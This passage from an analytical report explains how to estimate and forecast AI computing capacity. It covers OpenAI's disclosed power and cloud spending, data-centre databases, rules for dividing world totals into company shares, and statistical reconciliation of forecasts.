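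The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official statements with images of data centres in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and in Memphis. It found enough inconsistencies to conclude that nobody should rely on announced timelines or permits alone. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study supports the general approach but is not an independent test of Epoch AI's numbers.

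### Companies: OpenAI's gigawatts and its cloud bill

Some companies disclose their total computing capacity, so forecasters can start from that figure instead of adding up chips or buildings. OpenAI has said it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI begins by adjusting the power figure. Rounding could have shifted it by up to 50 megawatts in either direction. Epoch AI also sees a 10% chance that the figure is facility power, in which case the true IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. It allows for the possibility that OpenAI miscounted, and considers an undercount slightly more likely than an overcount. After these adjustments, the median is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

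The next step is to work out which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so the chips it added in one year should still be there the next. It added 0.4 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.3 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's addition matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling outside China at the time, after a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters for installation. It divides the added power among the models in that mix and converts each portion at that model's own rate:

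| Chip | Watts per installed chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 930 | about 340 |
| H100 or H200 | about 1,450 | about 690 |
| GB200 | about 2,090 | about 1,210 |

OpenAI's fleet averages about 890 H100e per megawatt, between the rates for the H100 and the GB200. A longer installation delay would lower the estimate, because more of the 2025 additions would be H100s and H200s rather than GB200s.

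Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's bill reflects the average fleet over that year, so to find the fleet at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's annual rate of spending by December and divided it by the cost of renting one H100e for a year. The result was 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. A fleet that size would cost about $21 billion a year at $1.45 per H100e-hour, which was in the middle of the range for long contracts in August 2025. Dividing the $16.3 billion bill by the same price would give only about 1.3 million, because OpenAI had fewer chips for most of the year.

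The two estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, and they rest on largely separate evidence. For the end of 2024 they are much further apart:

| | From power | From cloud bills |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at each year-end, while using the bills requires guessing how spending rose within the year. The power figure for 2024 is also rough, since an error of 50 megawatts would be 8% of that year's 0.6 gigawatts, compared with less than 3% of 1.9 gigawatts.

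The disagreement about 2024 has a large effect on OpenAI's apparent growth in 2025, which was 4.5-fold based on the power estimates and 3.2-fold based on the cloud bills. If the operational world total tripled, OpenAI's share grew by half in the first case and by less than a tenth in the second. A forecast that extends a company's recent growth depends as much on the older, weaker estimate as on the newer one.

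Nvidia's annual report loosely supports the size of the 2025 figure. It says one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue through the cloud providers that bought Nvidia's chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI was using about 13% of all the compute Nvidia had sold.

Epoch AI has made estimates like these for only five AI developers. Adding them up leaves out every other user of AI chips, so a world total built this way would still need an estimate for the rest.

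### What a partial sample leaves out

No list of sites or supercomputers is complete, so researchers estimate how much of the world's capacity their list covers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public information on about 500 systems and estimated that these held 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. Dividing a company's capacity in the dataset by the average coverage gives a good estimate of its true capacity only if the dataset's coverage of that company is close to the average. The table shows the results of this division for H100s, using the dataset's average coverage of 15% for large companies.

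| Company | H100s in the dataset | Scaled up | Public estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 149,000 | 993,000 | 350,000 |
| Microsoft | 118,000 | 787,000 | 475,000–855,000 |
| Google | 8,000 | 53,000 | 170,000 |
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 180,000 |

The method works for Microsoft, but it overestimates Meta's chips by a factor of nearly three and gives Google less than a third of the chips it bought in 2024 alone. Apple's count is zero, so no multiplier can correct it. Coverage also varies by chip, and the dataset includes at least 20% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Firms that sell chips or cloud services have reason to advertise their customers' systems, while a company that builds chips for itself has little to gain from publicizing them. Because coverage is so uneven, Pilz and colleagues don't report shares for individual companies.

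Epoch AI's database of sites has grown quickly since it opened in November 2025. Its first 13 sites, all in the United States, held about 2.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI put this at about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100e that chip makers had delivered. If a fifth of those deliveries were not yet installed, the 13 sites had about 21% of the compute that was running.

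By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. A few days later, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

Dividing 15.7 gigawatts by 46% suggests that the world's AI data centres have about 34 gigawatts of IT power. The interval for coverage gives a range of 20 to 52 gigawatts. The calculation assumes that the missing sites get as much compute per megawatt as the known ones. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, which tend to have older chips, so the missing sites probably get less compute per megawatt, which would make 34 gigawatts too low.

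Scaling up the compute in the same way would be circular. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the sites in its database with the world total from chip sales, so dividing the sites' compute by their coverage returns the chip-sales total. The site count on its own provides a minimum, since the world must have at least as much compute as researchers have found.

The known sites are also unusually large, partly because Epoch AI looks for the largest first and partly because large sites are easier to find. The five with the most power hold 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts and average nearly 900 megawatts each, while the other 94 average 120 megawatts. As researchers move on to smaller sites, each one adds less coverage. The database has more than seven times as many sites as at launch, but its estimated coverage has only about tripled. Many data centres below 100 megawatts remain uncounted and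 could together hold a lot of compute. A company that spreads its chips over many such data centres will look smaller in the database than a rival with one giant campus.

Growth in the database is an equally poor guide to growth in the world's capacity, because the database's total rises both when companies install chips and when researchers find a site that was already running. To measure growth, a forecaster has to follow the same sites over time, and even then the largest new campuses may be growing faster than the rest of the world's capacity.

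This kind of scaling explains why Epoch AI once estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, well above the 1.4 million that Amazon later announced. The estimate started from two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI expected them to hold about 1.3 million of the chips by January 2026 and judged that this was about half of Amazon's total. It now puts the Indiana campus at about 700,000 chips at the end of 2025, down from the million it had expected, and its figure for Mississippi works out to about 300,000. The two campuses therefore held nearly a quarter fewer chips than Epoch AI had expected, and they made up roughly 70% of Amazon's total rather than half.

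### Adding up announced projects

A list of sites becomes a forecast when it includes sites that companies are still building or planning. The simplest forecast adds up every announced project by its planned opening date. This usually overstates compute over the next year or two, because the same chips can appear in several announcements and many projects open late or never.

Double counting is easy because several companies can announce the same site. Crusoe developed Stargate Abilene, Oracle owns its chips and OpenAI uses them, so a forecaster working from press releases could count its 824 megawatts of IT power three times. Expansions can also be counted twice. Meta announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s in 2024 and later one of 100,000, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the large cluster included the smaller ones, so the total was somewhere between 100,000 and 148,000. Pilz and colleagues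 removed 92 of their 825 entries as possible duplicates, flagging any entry with more than a 25% chance of repeating another.

They also left out 113 planned systems, which included about 920,000 H100s, compared with 830,000 in the systems confirmed as running. Some of the planned chips may already have been made and sold, so adding planned sites to a total based on chip sales can also count chips twice.

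Delays are common even when construction is well advanced. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five US sites would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. The table compares its dates with the sites' IT power a year later. The last column estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 and by 1.4, Epoch AI's two standard ratios.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power, November 2026 | Facility power, November 2026 |
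|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2–1.5 GW |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.5–1.7 GW |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Oracle, Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW |

Fayetteville was apparently still short of 1 gigawatt eight months after its forecast date, and Prometheus six months after its own. Colossus 2 was late too. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and 2 combined at the end of March, so Colossus 2 alone can hardly have reached 1 gigawatt in February. New Carlisle had just over 600 megawatts of IT power in late 2025, so its January date also looks too early. Only Abilene shows no clear sign of having missed its date. Some of the shortfall may come from Epoch AI revising its estimates of the sites' size, and it had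 called Fayetteville borderline from the start.

Epoch AI did better on how large Colossus 2 would become. It expected 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and by the end of November the site had 1.475 million. Forecasts of a site's eventual size may therefore be more reliable than forecasts of when it will reach that size. But a forecast of the world total on a fixed date depends on timing as well. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the combined capacity of planned sites grew at that rate, a six-month delay to all of them would lower their total on any given date by about a third.

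A forecaster can discount for delay and cancellation by estimating, for each project, the chance that it goes ahead and the part that will be running by the forecast date. After removing duplicates, the expected total is

*E(t) = Σ pᵢ × Cᵢ × fᵢ(t)*

where *Cᵢ* is the planned capacity of project *i*, *pᵢ* is the probability that the company builds it, and *fᵢ(t)* is the fraction expected to be running by date *t* if it does. Take a 1,000-megawatt project with an 80% chance of going ahead, to be built in two equal phases. If the first phase has a 90% chance of being ready on time and the second 40%, the expected capacity is 0.8 × (450 + 200), or 520 megawatts. The announcement alone would have added 1,000.

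The probability assigned to each project should depend on how far along it is. Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has begun and the site has a significant chance of completion, which removes the most speculative announcements. Some risk remains even after construction begins. In January 2025, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin campus, which was already under construction.

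Delays at different projects can share a cause, so adding many projects together reduces the uncertainty less than it would if their delays were independent. In early 2025, overheating server racks delayed GB200 installations at many companies for months, and a shortage of memory or grid connections could delay dozens of sites at once. A forecaster should therefore test how the total changes if every project slips together, as well as if each slips separately.

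Further ahead, the error reverses, and a list of current projects undercounts capacity. Because Epoch AI waits for construction to begin, most of its future coverage extends only two to three years. Much of the capacity that opens after that will be on sites companies have not yet chosen, so growth appears to stop where the list ends. A forecaster has to add an estimate for unannounced projects, based on the same trends in spending and chip supply that top-down forecasts use.

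## Rules for dividing a total into shares

A forecaster who has a world total must then divide it among companies, countries or uses. The usual rules are to carry past shares forward, take shares from separate forecasts of each actor, divide the total in proportion to something easier to observe, such as spending, or extend the trend in the actors' relative sizes. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, these rules give between 0.8 and 1.6 million H100e, even when the forecaster knows the world total exactly. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million.

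### Carrying past shares forward

The simplest rule gives each actor the share it had at the latest date with data:

*sᵢ = Cᵢ(n) / T(n)*

Here *Cᵢ(n)* is the compute of actor *i* at the latest date *n*, and *T(n)* is the world total at that date. Multiplying *sᵢ* by the forecast total gives the forecast for that actor. The rule needs data for only one date, but it assumes that every actor will grow as fast as the total. If the world total triples while a company's compute grows 4.5-fold, the forecast for that company will be 3/4.5, or two thirds, of the true figure.

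Two other rules use more of the past. Both go back to Gross and Sohl, who studied ways of dividing a product line's sales forecast among its products in 1990. One takes the average of the actor's past shares:

*sᵢ = (1/n) × Σₜ Cᵢ(t) / T(t)*

The other adds up the actor's past values and divides by the sum of the past totals:

*sᵢ = Σₜ Cᵢ(t) / Σₜ T(t)*

Averaging works well when shares move up and down around a steady level, because the temporary movements cancel, but it lags when a share keeps moving in one direction. Both averaging rules need data from several dates. The average of past shares counts every year equally, while the share of summed values gives more weight to years with a larger total. If the total multiplies by *g* each year, the latest year's weight in a long history is about 1 − 1/*g*, which is two thirds when the total triples each year and one sixth when it grows 20% a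 year. Total AI compute grows quickly, so the share of summed values stays fairly close to the latest share.

If no chips have been retired, an actor's share of all past additions equals its share of today's stock. A forecaster who uses that share to divide next year's chip sales assumes that each buyer will take the same share of new chips as it holds of existing ones.

None of these rules can predict a new entrant, because they give a share of zero to any actor with no past compute. For example, Dean expected the leading AI company to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to own about 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, which no average of past ownership shares could have predicted.

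### Shares of separate forecasts

Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman proposed a rule in 2009 that replaces past values with forecasts. The forecaster predicts each actor's compute without regard to the others, then keeps only the relative sizes:

*sᵢ = Ĉᵢ / Σⱼ Ĉⱼ*

*Ĉᵢ* is the separate forecast for actor *i*, and the sum covers every actor, including "Other". Errors common to all the forecasts cancel, so if each one is 20% too high, the shares are still right. The rule requires enough history, or other evidence such as signed contracts, to forecast every actor. It also requires a forecast for "Other", since leaving that out would assign the whole world total to the named actors.

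When a total is divided in stages, the forecaster multiplies the shares at each stage. If Google has 21% of the world's operating compute and Google DeepMind uses 46% of Google's, as Epoch AI's median estimates imply for the end of 2025, then DeepMind has about 10% of the world's. English and Abolghasemi (2023) give a general formula in *Improving the Forecast Accuracy of Wind Power by Leveraging Multiple Hierarchical Structure*. To divide a forecast of total wind power, they preferred shares calculated from forecasts over historical averages because shares calculated from forecasts can change over time.

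Some evidence suggests that shares of forecasts work better than historical shares. *Optimal Combination Forecasts on Retail Multi-Dimensional Sales Data* (Roque, Fernandes and Silva, 2019) describes an early study of tourism demand that compared top-down rules with a method that combines forecasts from every level. The combined method beat every top-down rule except shares of forecasts. Top-down forecasts in general can still be biased. Tourism demand doesn't normally triple in a year, so the study is only weak support for using shares of forecasts to divide AI compute.

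### Dividing by a proxy

A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute each actor has can divide the total by a proxy, such as capital spending:

*sᵢ = xᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼ*

Here *xᵢ* is the amount actor *i* spends. This rule needs no history of shares, and companies announce their budgets ahead of time. But it assumes that every actor gets the same compute per dollar. Dean's estimates for 2024 show how wrong this assumption can be. The shares below are of the five companies' combined total.

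| Company | Spending on AI servers | Share of spending | H100e added | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $32 billion | 30% | 800,000 | 25% |
| Amazon | $26 billion | 24% | 700,000 | 22% |
| Google | $22 billion | 21% | 1,000,000 | 31% |
| Meta | $20 billion | 19% | 550,000 | 17% |
| xAI | $7 billion | 7% | 200,000 | 6% |

Google paid about $22,000 per H100e, largely because it designs its own chips, while Microsoft paid about $39,000. Dividing the 3.25 million H100e by spending would give Google about 670,000 instead of a million, and Microsoft about 970,000 instead of 800,000. Microsoft would appear to have added the most compute, although Google actually did.

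Price differences between countries can be even larger. In Epoch AI's sales data, the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, costs $12,000, or about $80,000 per H100e, compared with $25,000 for an H100. Buyers spent roughly $11.6 billion on H20s in 2024 and got 144,000 H100e. A forecaster who assumed everyone paid the H100's price would credit them with about 460,000 H100e, more than three times the compute they received.

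If the forecaster knows what each actor pays per H100e, *cᵢ*, the correction is simple:

*sᵢ = (xᵢ/cᵢ) / Σⱼ (xⱼ/cⱼ)*

This method is difficult because it also requires forecasting prices. Dean expected the price gap between Google and Microsoft to nearly close in 2025, with Google paying $20,000 per H100e and Microsoft $23,000. He forecast that Google would spend $44 billion and so add 2.2 million H100e, but Epoch AI's median estimates imply that it added about 3.6 million. His forecast for Meta was much closer, at 1.6 million compared with Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Google may have spent more than Dean expected, but he probably also overestimated its cost per H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e costs only about $4,400 per H100e, excluding servers and networking.

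Another way to handle unequal prices is to use the proxy's growth instead of its level. The forecaster starts from the last known share, multiplies it by the actor's growth in spending, divides by the growth in total spending, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Unequal prices then cause an error only if relative prices change, so a company that always pays half the average price causes none. This method needs at least one earlier division of compute to start from.

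### Extending the ratios between shares

The historical rules don't account for trends, but a rising share that keeps growing at the same rate eventually exceeds 100%. OpenAI's compute rose from 5.8% of all chips sold to 8.7% in 2025, and at that growth rate it would pass 100% in 2031. A falling share extended in a straight line eventually becomes negative.

Compositional data analysis, which the statistician John Aitchison developed in the 1980s for data that must sum to a whole, avoids both problems by working with ratios between shares. The forecaster picks one actor as a reference, often the rest of the world, and takes the logarithm of every other actor's share relative to it:

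*zᵢ(t) = ln(sᵢ(t) / s₀(t))*

Here *s₀* is the reference actor's share. A log-ratio can take any value, positive or negative, so the forecaster can safely extend it in a straight line by adding its average yearly change, *dᵢ*:

*zᵢ(n + 1) = zᵢ(n) + dᵢ*

The last step turns the log-ratios back into shares:

*sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))* and *s₀ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))*

The sums cover every actor except the reference. Exponentials are always positive, and every share has the same denominator, so each share lies between 0 and 1 and the shares sum to 1. With straight-line extrapolation, the choice of reference doesn't affect the shares. In the OpenAI example, the method gives 46% in 2030 and 57% in 2031, instead of more than 100%.

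The method assumes that each actor keeps its growth advantage or disadvantage over the others. The world total cancels out of *sᵢ/s₀*, so *dᵢ* is the logarithm of the actor's growth factor minus the logarithm of the reference's. Extending log-ratios therefore gives the same shares as repeating each actor's past growth and then taking shares of the resulting forecasts.

The rule needs shares from at least two dates, and every share must be above zero because zero has no logarithm. It is sensitive to errors in small early values. It can also give implausible, though never impossible, shares, because any actor that keeps growing faster than all the others eventually approaches 100%.

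### The rules applied to OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI is a good test case because its compute can be estimated from its disclosed power for three consecutive year-ends. Epoch AI puts that compute at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. Adding up the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's sales data gives a world stock of 1.57 million H100e at the end of 2023, about 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and about 20 million at the end of 2025.

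OpenAI's share of chips sold was 6.6% in 2023, 5.8% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2025. These percentages understate its share of running compute, but this error cancels out in forecasts as long as the fraction of sold chips that are installed stays constant.

In this test, every rule uses the true total for 2025, so any error comes from the share. The separate forecasts assume that OpenAI and everyone else each grow as they did in 2024. The proxy is spending growth in 2025, when OpenAI's cloud bill rose 2.4-fold and, according to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' capital spending rose 70%. Forecasts are in millions of H100e, with the error against 1.74 million in brackets.

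| Rule | Chips in Epoch AI's data | With older chips added |
|---|---|---|
| Latest share | 1.16 (−34%) | 1.00 (−43%) |
| Average of past shares | 1.23 (−29%) | 0.84 (−52%) |
| Share of summed past values | 1.19 (−32%) | 0.91 (−48%) |
| Shares of separate forecasts | 1.02 (−41%) | 1.46 (−16%) |
| Extended log-ratios | 1.02 (−41%) | 1.46 (−16%) |
| Growth in spending | 1.63 (−6%) | 1.41 (−19%) |

The last column includes more old chips in the world total. Epoch AI's counts begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so they miss a larger fraction of the stock in 2023 than in later years. For the same reason, Epoch AI starts its own comparison of hyperscalers' shares in 2024. Dean assumes about 2 million H100e existed before 2023, whereas Epoch AI's data include only about 0.3 million from 2022. Adding the missing 1.7 million to the total at all three dates changes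 the apparent decline in OpenAI's share in 2024 to a rise, from 3.1% to 4.6%.

Including the older chips in the data matters as much here as the choice of rule. Log-ratios do worst without those chips, because they extend a decline that probably never happened, but they do better than any historical rule once the chips are included.

The separate forecast for OpenAI in the first column is 1.45 million H100e before it is scaled to fit the world total, which is only 17% too low. Scaling makes it less accurate because repeating 2024's growth for everyone else gives nearly 27 million H100e, far more than the whole world had. To match the world total, the rule cuts OpenAI's forecast by the same proportion as everyone else's.

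Growth in spending comes closest in the first column, but some of that is luck. It compares a rental bill, which covers chips already running, with capital spending, which buys chips that may start running later. It also uses OpenAI's actual bill for 2025, which nobody knew at the start of the year. Using the size of that bill instead of its growth gives a very poor estimate, because a year's rent is much less than the cost of buying the chips. OpenAI's $16.3 billion was about 4% of the $400 billion that Dean expected the world to spend on AI data centres in 2025, a share that would give OpenAI only 0.8 million H100e.

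### How much one case can show

This case can't establish which rule is best. Any rule that holds shares near their past level will underestimate a company whose share rises quickly, as OpenAI's did in 2025, and overestimate one whose share falls. OpenAI is also not a random choice, because it is one of the fastest-growing users of compute and the only frontier lab to have disclosed its power capacity over several years.

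Even for OpenAI, the errors in the table are uncertain. Its disclosed 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 is rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Rounding alone could therefore put the log-ratio forecast in the first column anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4 million. The latest-share rule depends more on the figure for 2024. Epoch AI's alternative estimate for that year, based on cloud bills, is 506,000 H100e. Tripling it gives 1.52 million, 7% below the 1.64 million estimated from cloud bills for 2025. If the cloud bills are the better guide to OpenAI's compute, most of the rule's error disappears.

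The timing of installation matters less. If chips take one quarter to install, the world's operating compute grew about 3.2-fold in 2025, and the latest-share forecast rises only from 1.16 million to 1.24 million.

Dean's judgement did better than any of these calculations, though a single good forecast may be luck. In April 2025 he expected the leading AI company to use about 9% of the world's compute around the end of the year, which would be 1.8 million of the 20 million sold. He had assumed that demand and investment would concentrate compute in a few companies, which he could not have learned from an average of past shares.

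The other frontier labs are a rough check on the latest-share rule. If the world total tripled, Epoch AI's median estimates imply that the rule would also have been too low for Anthropic by 47%, Meta Superintelligence Labs by 25%, Google DeepMind by 20% and SpaceXAI by 4%. These four results are not independent, because the 2024 estimates are rough reconstructions and all the labs benefited from the same boom. The five labs' combined share of chips sold rose from 22% to 31%. Since shares must sum to 1, the rule would have overestimated the rest of the world by about 13%.

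## Making totals and parts agree

Forecasters often predict the world's AI compute and each company's compute separately, and the parts rarely add up to the total. Forecasts are coherent if the parts add up exactly, and adjusting them until they do is called reconciliation. The simplest method scales every part by the same factor, which treats the forecast of the total as exact. Statistical methods instead change the least certain forecasts most, but they need a record of past errors. That record hardly exists for AI compute, so forecasters have to judge which forecasts to trust.

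### Why separate forecasts disagree

Separate forecasts can disagree because different teams make them, or because one team uses different data and methods for each series (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*). For example, a forecast of the world total might be based on chip makers' revenue, and a forecast for OpenAI on its power capacity. *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) shows that if every forecast were the true expected value given the same information, the parts would add up to the total. When they don't, either the forecasts use different information or at least one is not the true expected value given its information.

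Forecasts of the total and of its parts can disagree even when they extrapolate the same data in the same way. Suppose one company's compute grew from 5 to 20 units last year, while everyone else's grew from 95 to 190. Repeating each growth factor gives 80 and 380 units next year, or 460 in all. But the total grew from 100 to 210, and repeating that growth factor gives only 441. Forecasts made this way for the parts always sum to more than the forecast for the total, unless every part grew at the same rate.

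### Writing the adjustment as a matrix

Most reconciliation methods fit one formula. Take a total made up of parts A and B. The summing matrix *S* shows how the parts make up every series. Its rows are (1, 1) for the total, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so multiplying *S* by the two parts gives all three values. A second matrix, *G*, turns the three separate forecasts into new forecasts for the two parts. The reconciled forecasts are

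*ỹ = S G ŷ*

where *ŷ* lists the base forecasts, the ones made without regard to each other, and *ỹ* lists the reconciled ones. The result is always coherent because the last step adds up the parts.

Methods differ only in *G*, whose rows contain the weights that each new part gives to the old forecasts. Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, write the two traditional methods this way. For two parts, with the weights in the order total, A, B, they are:

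| Method | Weights for A | Weights for B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Top-down, with shares of 60% and 40% | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 |

Bottom-up forecasting doesn't use the forecast of the total, and top-down forecasting uses the forecasts of the parts only to set the shares, if at all.

Middle-out combines the two and needs at least three levels, such as the world, companies, and the labs and other divisions inside each company. The forecaster starts with the companies, adds them up to get the world total and divides each company's compute among its divisions. If Google DeepMind uses 46% of Google's compute, its row of *G* has 0.46 in the column for Google and zeros elsewhere.

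According to Mancuso, Piccialli and Sudoso (2020), in *A machine learning approach for forecasting hierarchical time series*, top-down forecasting works well when the total is easy to forecast and the parts are noisy, while bottom-up forecasting keeps detail that is lost in the total. Middle-out forecasting starts from the level with the most reliable forecasts. For AI compute that may well be the company level, because companies disclose more about their overall capacity than about how they divide it.

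### When fixed shares cause bias

A forecast is unbiased if its errors average zero. Papers on hierarchical forecasting often claim that top-down methods can never give unbiased forecasts for the parts, even when the forecast of the total is unbiased. The claim rests on the condition *GS = I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Any *G* that meets this condition does not change forecasts that already add up. Top-down fails it because it replaces the forecasts of the parts with fixed fractions of the total, even if they already added up.

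Suppose A and B will each average 50 next year, and the forecast of the total is 100, which is right on average. A forecaster who uses last year's shares of 60% and 40% will predict 60 for A and 40 for B. The forecast for A will be 10 too high on average, and improving the forecast of the total won't fix that.

However, Nguyen and colleagues show that dividing a total by fixed shares can give unbiased parts. In their counterexample, two parts have the same average and respond equally to a common influence. Each part's expected value is therefore always half the total, so dividing an unbiased total in half gives unbiased parts. The condition *GS = I* guarantees that reconciliation adds no bias, but a method can fail it and still be unbiased. Fixed shares cause no bias if each part's expected value is always the same fraction of the expected total, which is unlikely for AI companies with very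 different growth rates.

A share that is right on average can also make the forecast of a company's compute too low if the share tends to rise with the total. Suppose a slow scenario and a boom are equally likely. In the slow scenario the world has 100 units and the company has 20% of them. In the boom the world has 200 units and the company has 30%. Multiplying the average total by the average share gives 150 × 25%, or 37.5 units. But the company has 20 units in the slow scenario and 60 in the boom, an average of 40.

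### Minimum-trace reconciliation

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman introduced minimum-trace reconciliation in 2019. It uses every forecast and gives more weight to the more accurate ones:

*G = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹*

Here *S′* is *S* with its rows and columns swapped, and *W* is the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' errors. The diagonal of *W* contains each forecast's error variance, which is its average squared error if the forecast is unbiased. Each other entry measures how much two forecasts' errors move together. Among all methods with *GS = I*, this one gives reconciled forecasts with the smallest sum of error variances, which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of their error covariance matrix.

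Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 for the total, 50 for A and 40 for B. The errors are independent, with variances of 100, 100 and 25.

| | Base forecast | Error variance | Minimum-trace | Proportional scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 | 95.6 | 100 |
| A | 50 | 100 | 54.4 | 55.6 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 41.1 | 44.4 |

The total is 10 more than the sum of the parts. When errors are independent, each forecast moves by a fraction of this gap equal to its variance divided by the sum of the variances, 225. The total falls by 10 × 100/225, or 4.4, A rises by 4.4, and B rises by 1.1. (The parts in the table appear to sum to 95.5 because of rounding.) If the variances are right, reconciliation also makes every forecast more accurate, lowering the error variance from 100 to 56 for the total and for A, and from 25 to 22 for B.

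Proportional scaling keeps the total at 100 and multiplies both parts by 100/90. This raises B by 4.4, four times as much as minimum-trace does, although B is the most certain of the three forecasts. The two methods agree if the errors are independent, the total is known exactly and each part's error variance is proportional to its size. These conditions can be a reasonable approximation when the total comes from a chip maker's accounts, but they are a poor one when it is a forecast for several years ahead.

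Li and colleagues explain these numbers more intuitively by proving that minimum-trace is the same as finding every independent way to forecast a part and taking the best weighted average. In the example, the direct forecast of A is 50, with a variance of 100. Subtracting B from the total gives an indirect forecast of 60, with a variance of 100 + 25, or 125. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its variance gives 5/9 × 50 + 4/9 × 60, or 54.4. For B, the direct forecast of 40 gets a weight of 8/9 because the indirect forecast, 50, includes the large errors of both A and the total.

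If A and B tend to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the reconciled forecasts become 96.4 for the total, 54.5 for A and 41.8 for B. B now rises by 1.8 instead of 1.1, because the gap suggests that A is too low, and B is usually too low when A is. Estimates of AI compute can have correlated errors like these because many companies' estimates depend on the same figure for Nvidia's total sales, and an error in that figure can push them all in the same direction.

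A forecaster who knows nothing about past errors can replace *W* with the identity matrix, which gives the least-squares method that Hyndman and colleagues proposed in 2011. It changes every forecast in the example by the same amount, giving 96.7, 53.3 and 43.3. Equal changes make little sense for actors of very different sizes. If a world forecast exceeded the sum of five companies and "Other" by 3.5 million H100e, least squares would lower the world total by 500,000 and raise every part by 500,000, including a company forecast to have only 100,000.

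### Tests in other fields

Minimum-trace reconciliation often improves forecasts, but not always at every level. Aikawa and colleagues compared methods on four datasets. The table gives each method's mean absolute error divided by the base forecasts' error, so a number below 1 is an improvement. The figures for parts are averages over the most detailed series.

| Data | History | Top-down, parts | Minimum-trace, total | Minimum-trace, parts | Robust, total | Robust, parts |
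|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian births | 516 months | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Australian tourism | 68 quarters | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Walmart sales | 261 weeks | 1.62 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Swiss electricity | 353 days | 1.81 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.04 |

Top-down reconciliation made the forecasts of the parts worse in three of the four datasets. Minimum-trace reconciliation did better than top-down for the parts in all four, though on electricity demand it did slightly worse than no reconciliation.

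Aikawa and colleagues developed the robust method. Minimum-trace treats the estimated *W* as correct, but a limited history may give a poor estimate, and the pattern of errors may change. The robust method resamples the past data 5,000 times to find a plausible range for the inverse of *W*, then chooses the *G* that performs best in the worst case within that range. It gave the most accurate total in all four datasets. For the parts, it was more accurate than minimum-trace on births and Walmart sales but less accurate on tourism and electricity, perhaps because the ordinary estimate of *W* was good there and allowing for errors in it made the forecasts worse.

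Nguyen and colleagues also tested minimum-trace on 112 monthly series of Australian tourism data, with at least 120 months of history. With one standard set of base forecasts, it reduced the mean squared error by about 6% for the 77 regions but increased it by 16% for the national total. In the quarterly tourism data in the table, the same method cut the national error by a third. Reconciliation can therefore make forecasts of the same kind of total more or less accurate, depending on the base forecasts and the period.

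Nguyen and colleagues also prove that minimum-trace corrects forecasts only in response to mismatches. It measures how past errors in each part varied with past gaps between the total and the sum of the parts, then applies the same relationship to the current gap. If the forecasts already add up, it changes nothing, however wrong they are. For example, if a forecaster uses the same mistaken rate to convert power capacity into H100e for every company and for the world, all the forecasts will be wrong by the same percentage. They will still add up, so reconciliation won't correct them.

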